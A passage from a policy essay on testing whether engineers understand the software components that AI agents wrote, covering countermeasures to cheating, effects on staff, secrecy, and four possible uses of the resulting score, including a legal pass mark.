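Most of these tricks have a countermeasure. The examiner can compare the list of components with the version history and ask why any have disappeared. The company can name the people responsible before the draw, and a regulator can choose the examiner. Cramming matters less if the questions cover the whole component, since an engineer who studies all of it before the test learns something. An unannounced retest of a few people two months later would show how much they remembered. Someone determined to cheat could still evade these checks, and the temptation grows with the penalty for a low score.

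### Effects on staff, and secrecy

Engineers have good reason to fear that managers will use the results against them. Someone who takes over a difficult component that an agent wrote is likely to score worse than someone who looks after a simple one. If scores affected pay, people would avoid the components that most need an owner. Giving managers only team totals, as suggested earlier, would help. But managers have to know which component has a problem in order to fix it, and they know who is responsible for each one. The company therefore can't promise complete anonymity, though it can promise not to use failures in decisions about pay or promotion.

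Companies have their own reasons to keep the questions and results secret. Detailed questions reveal how a system works, and a list of poorly understood components would help an attacker choose where to hide a fault. Chan and colleagues consider defect rates moderately to highly sensitive because they could expose weak oversight, and comprehension scores would probably be similarly sensitive. An examiner could protect the company by working on its premises and leaving the questions there, but outsiders would then have to trust the examiner that the questions were hard enough.

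### Four uses of the score

How much these problems matter depends on who sees the score and what happens when it is low.

| Use | What happens to the result | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal warning | Managers study or restrict poorly understood components | Little reason to cheat | Managers can ignore it |
| Confidential report | A regulator sees the score and the method | An outsider can ask questions | The public can't check the regulator |
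| Public figure | Anyone can follow the trend | Public pressure to improve | Companies will prefer easy questions |
| Legal threshold | A low score brings a penalty | Companies can't ignore it | Chance and gaming matter most |

Using a comprehension test internally requires the least proof that the test is valid, because a mistaken warning does little harm. A company might, for example, require a second reviewer for an agent's changes to a component until the component's owner has passed the test. Managers under pressure to release a product could waive the rule, so someone outside the team should record each exception.

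Confidential reports would give a regulator some way to notice that. CSET describes a two-tier arrangement in which companies give sensitive details to the government and more general reports to the public. It also warns that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally, and that rules written into law may soon become outdated. Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals for some sensitive metrics, but totals would hide the companies that most need attention. Five developers average 70% whether they all score 70% or four score 80% and one scores 30%.

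A company's published comprehension score can be informative over time if the examiner confirms that the method hasn't changed. Comparing scores between companies is much riskier, because one developer's 80% may reflect easier questions or a shorter list of critical components than another's 65%. A ranking could therefore place the wrong company ahead.

A legal threshold would also fail some companies, and pass others, by chance. Suppose the law requires a score of 70% on 60 tests. A company whose staff understand 75% of its components would fail about 15% of the time, and would have a nearly 50% chance of failing at least once in four quarters. A company at 65% would pass about a quarter of the time. Larger samples would reduce these errors, but nobody has established that 70% is safe and 60% is not. A regulator could now require developers to run the tests and report the method and results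 confidentially, without setting a pass mark. After a few years, it could compare the scores with how quickly each company found and repaired its serious faults, and judge whether any threshold made sense.
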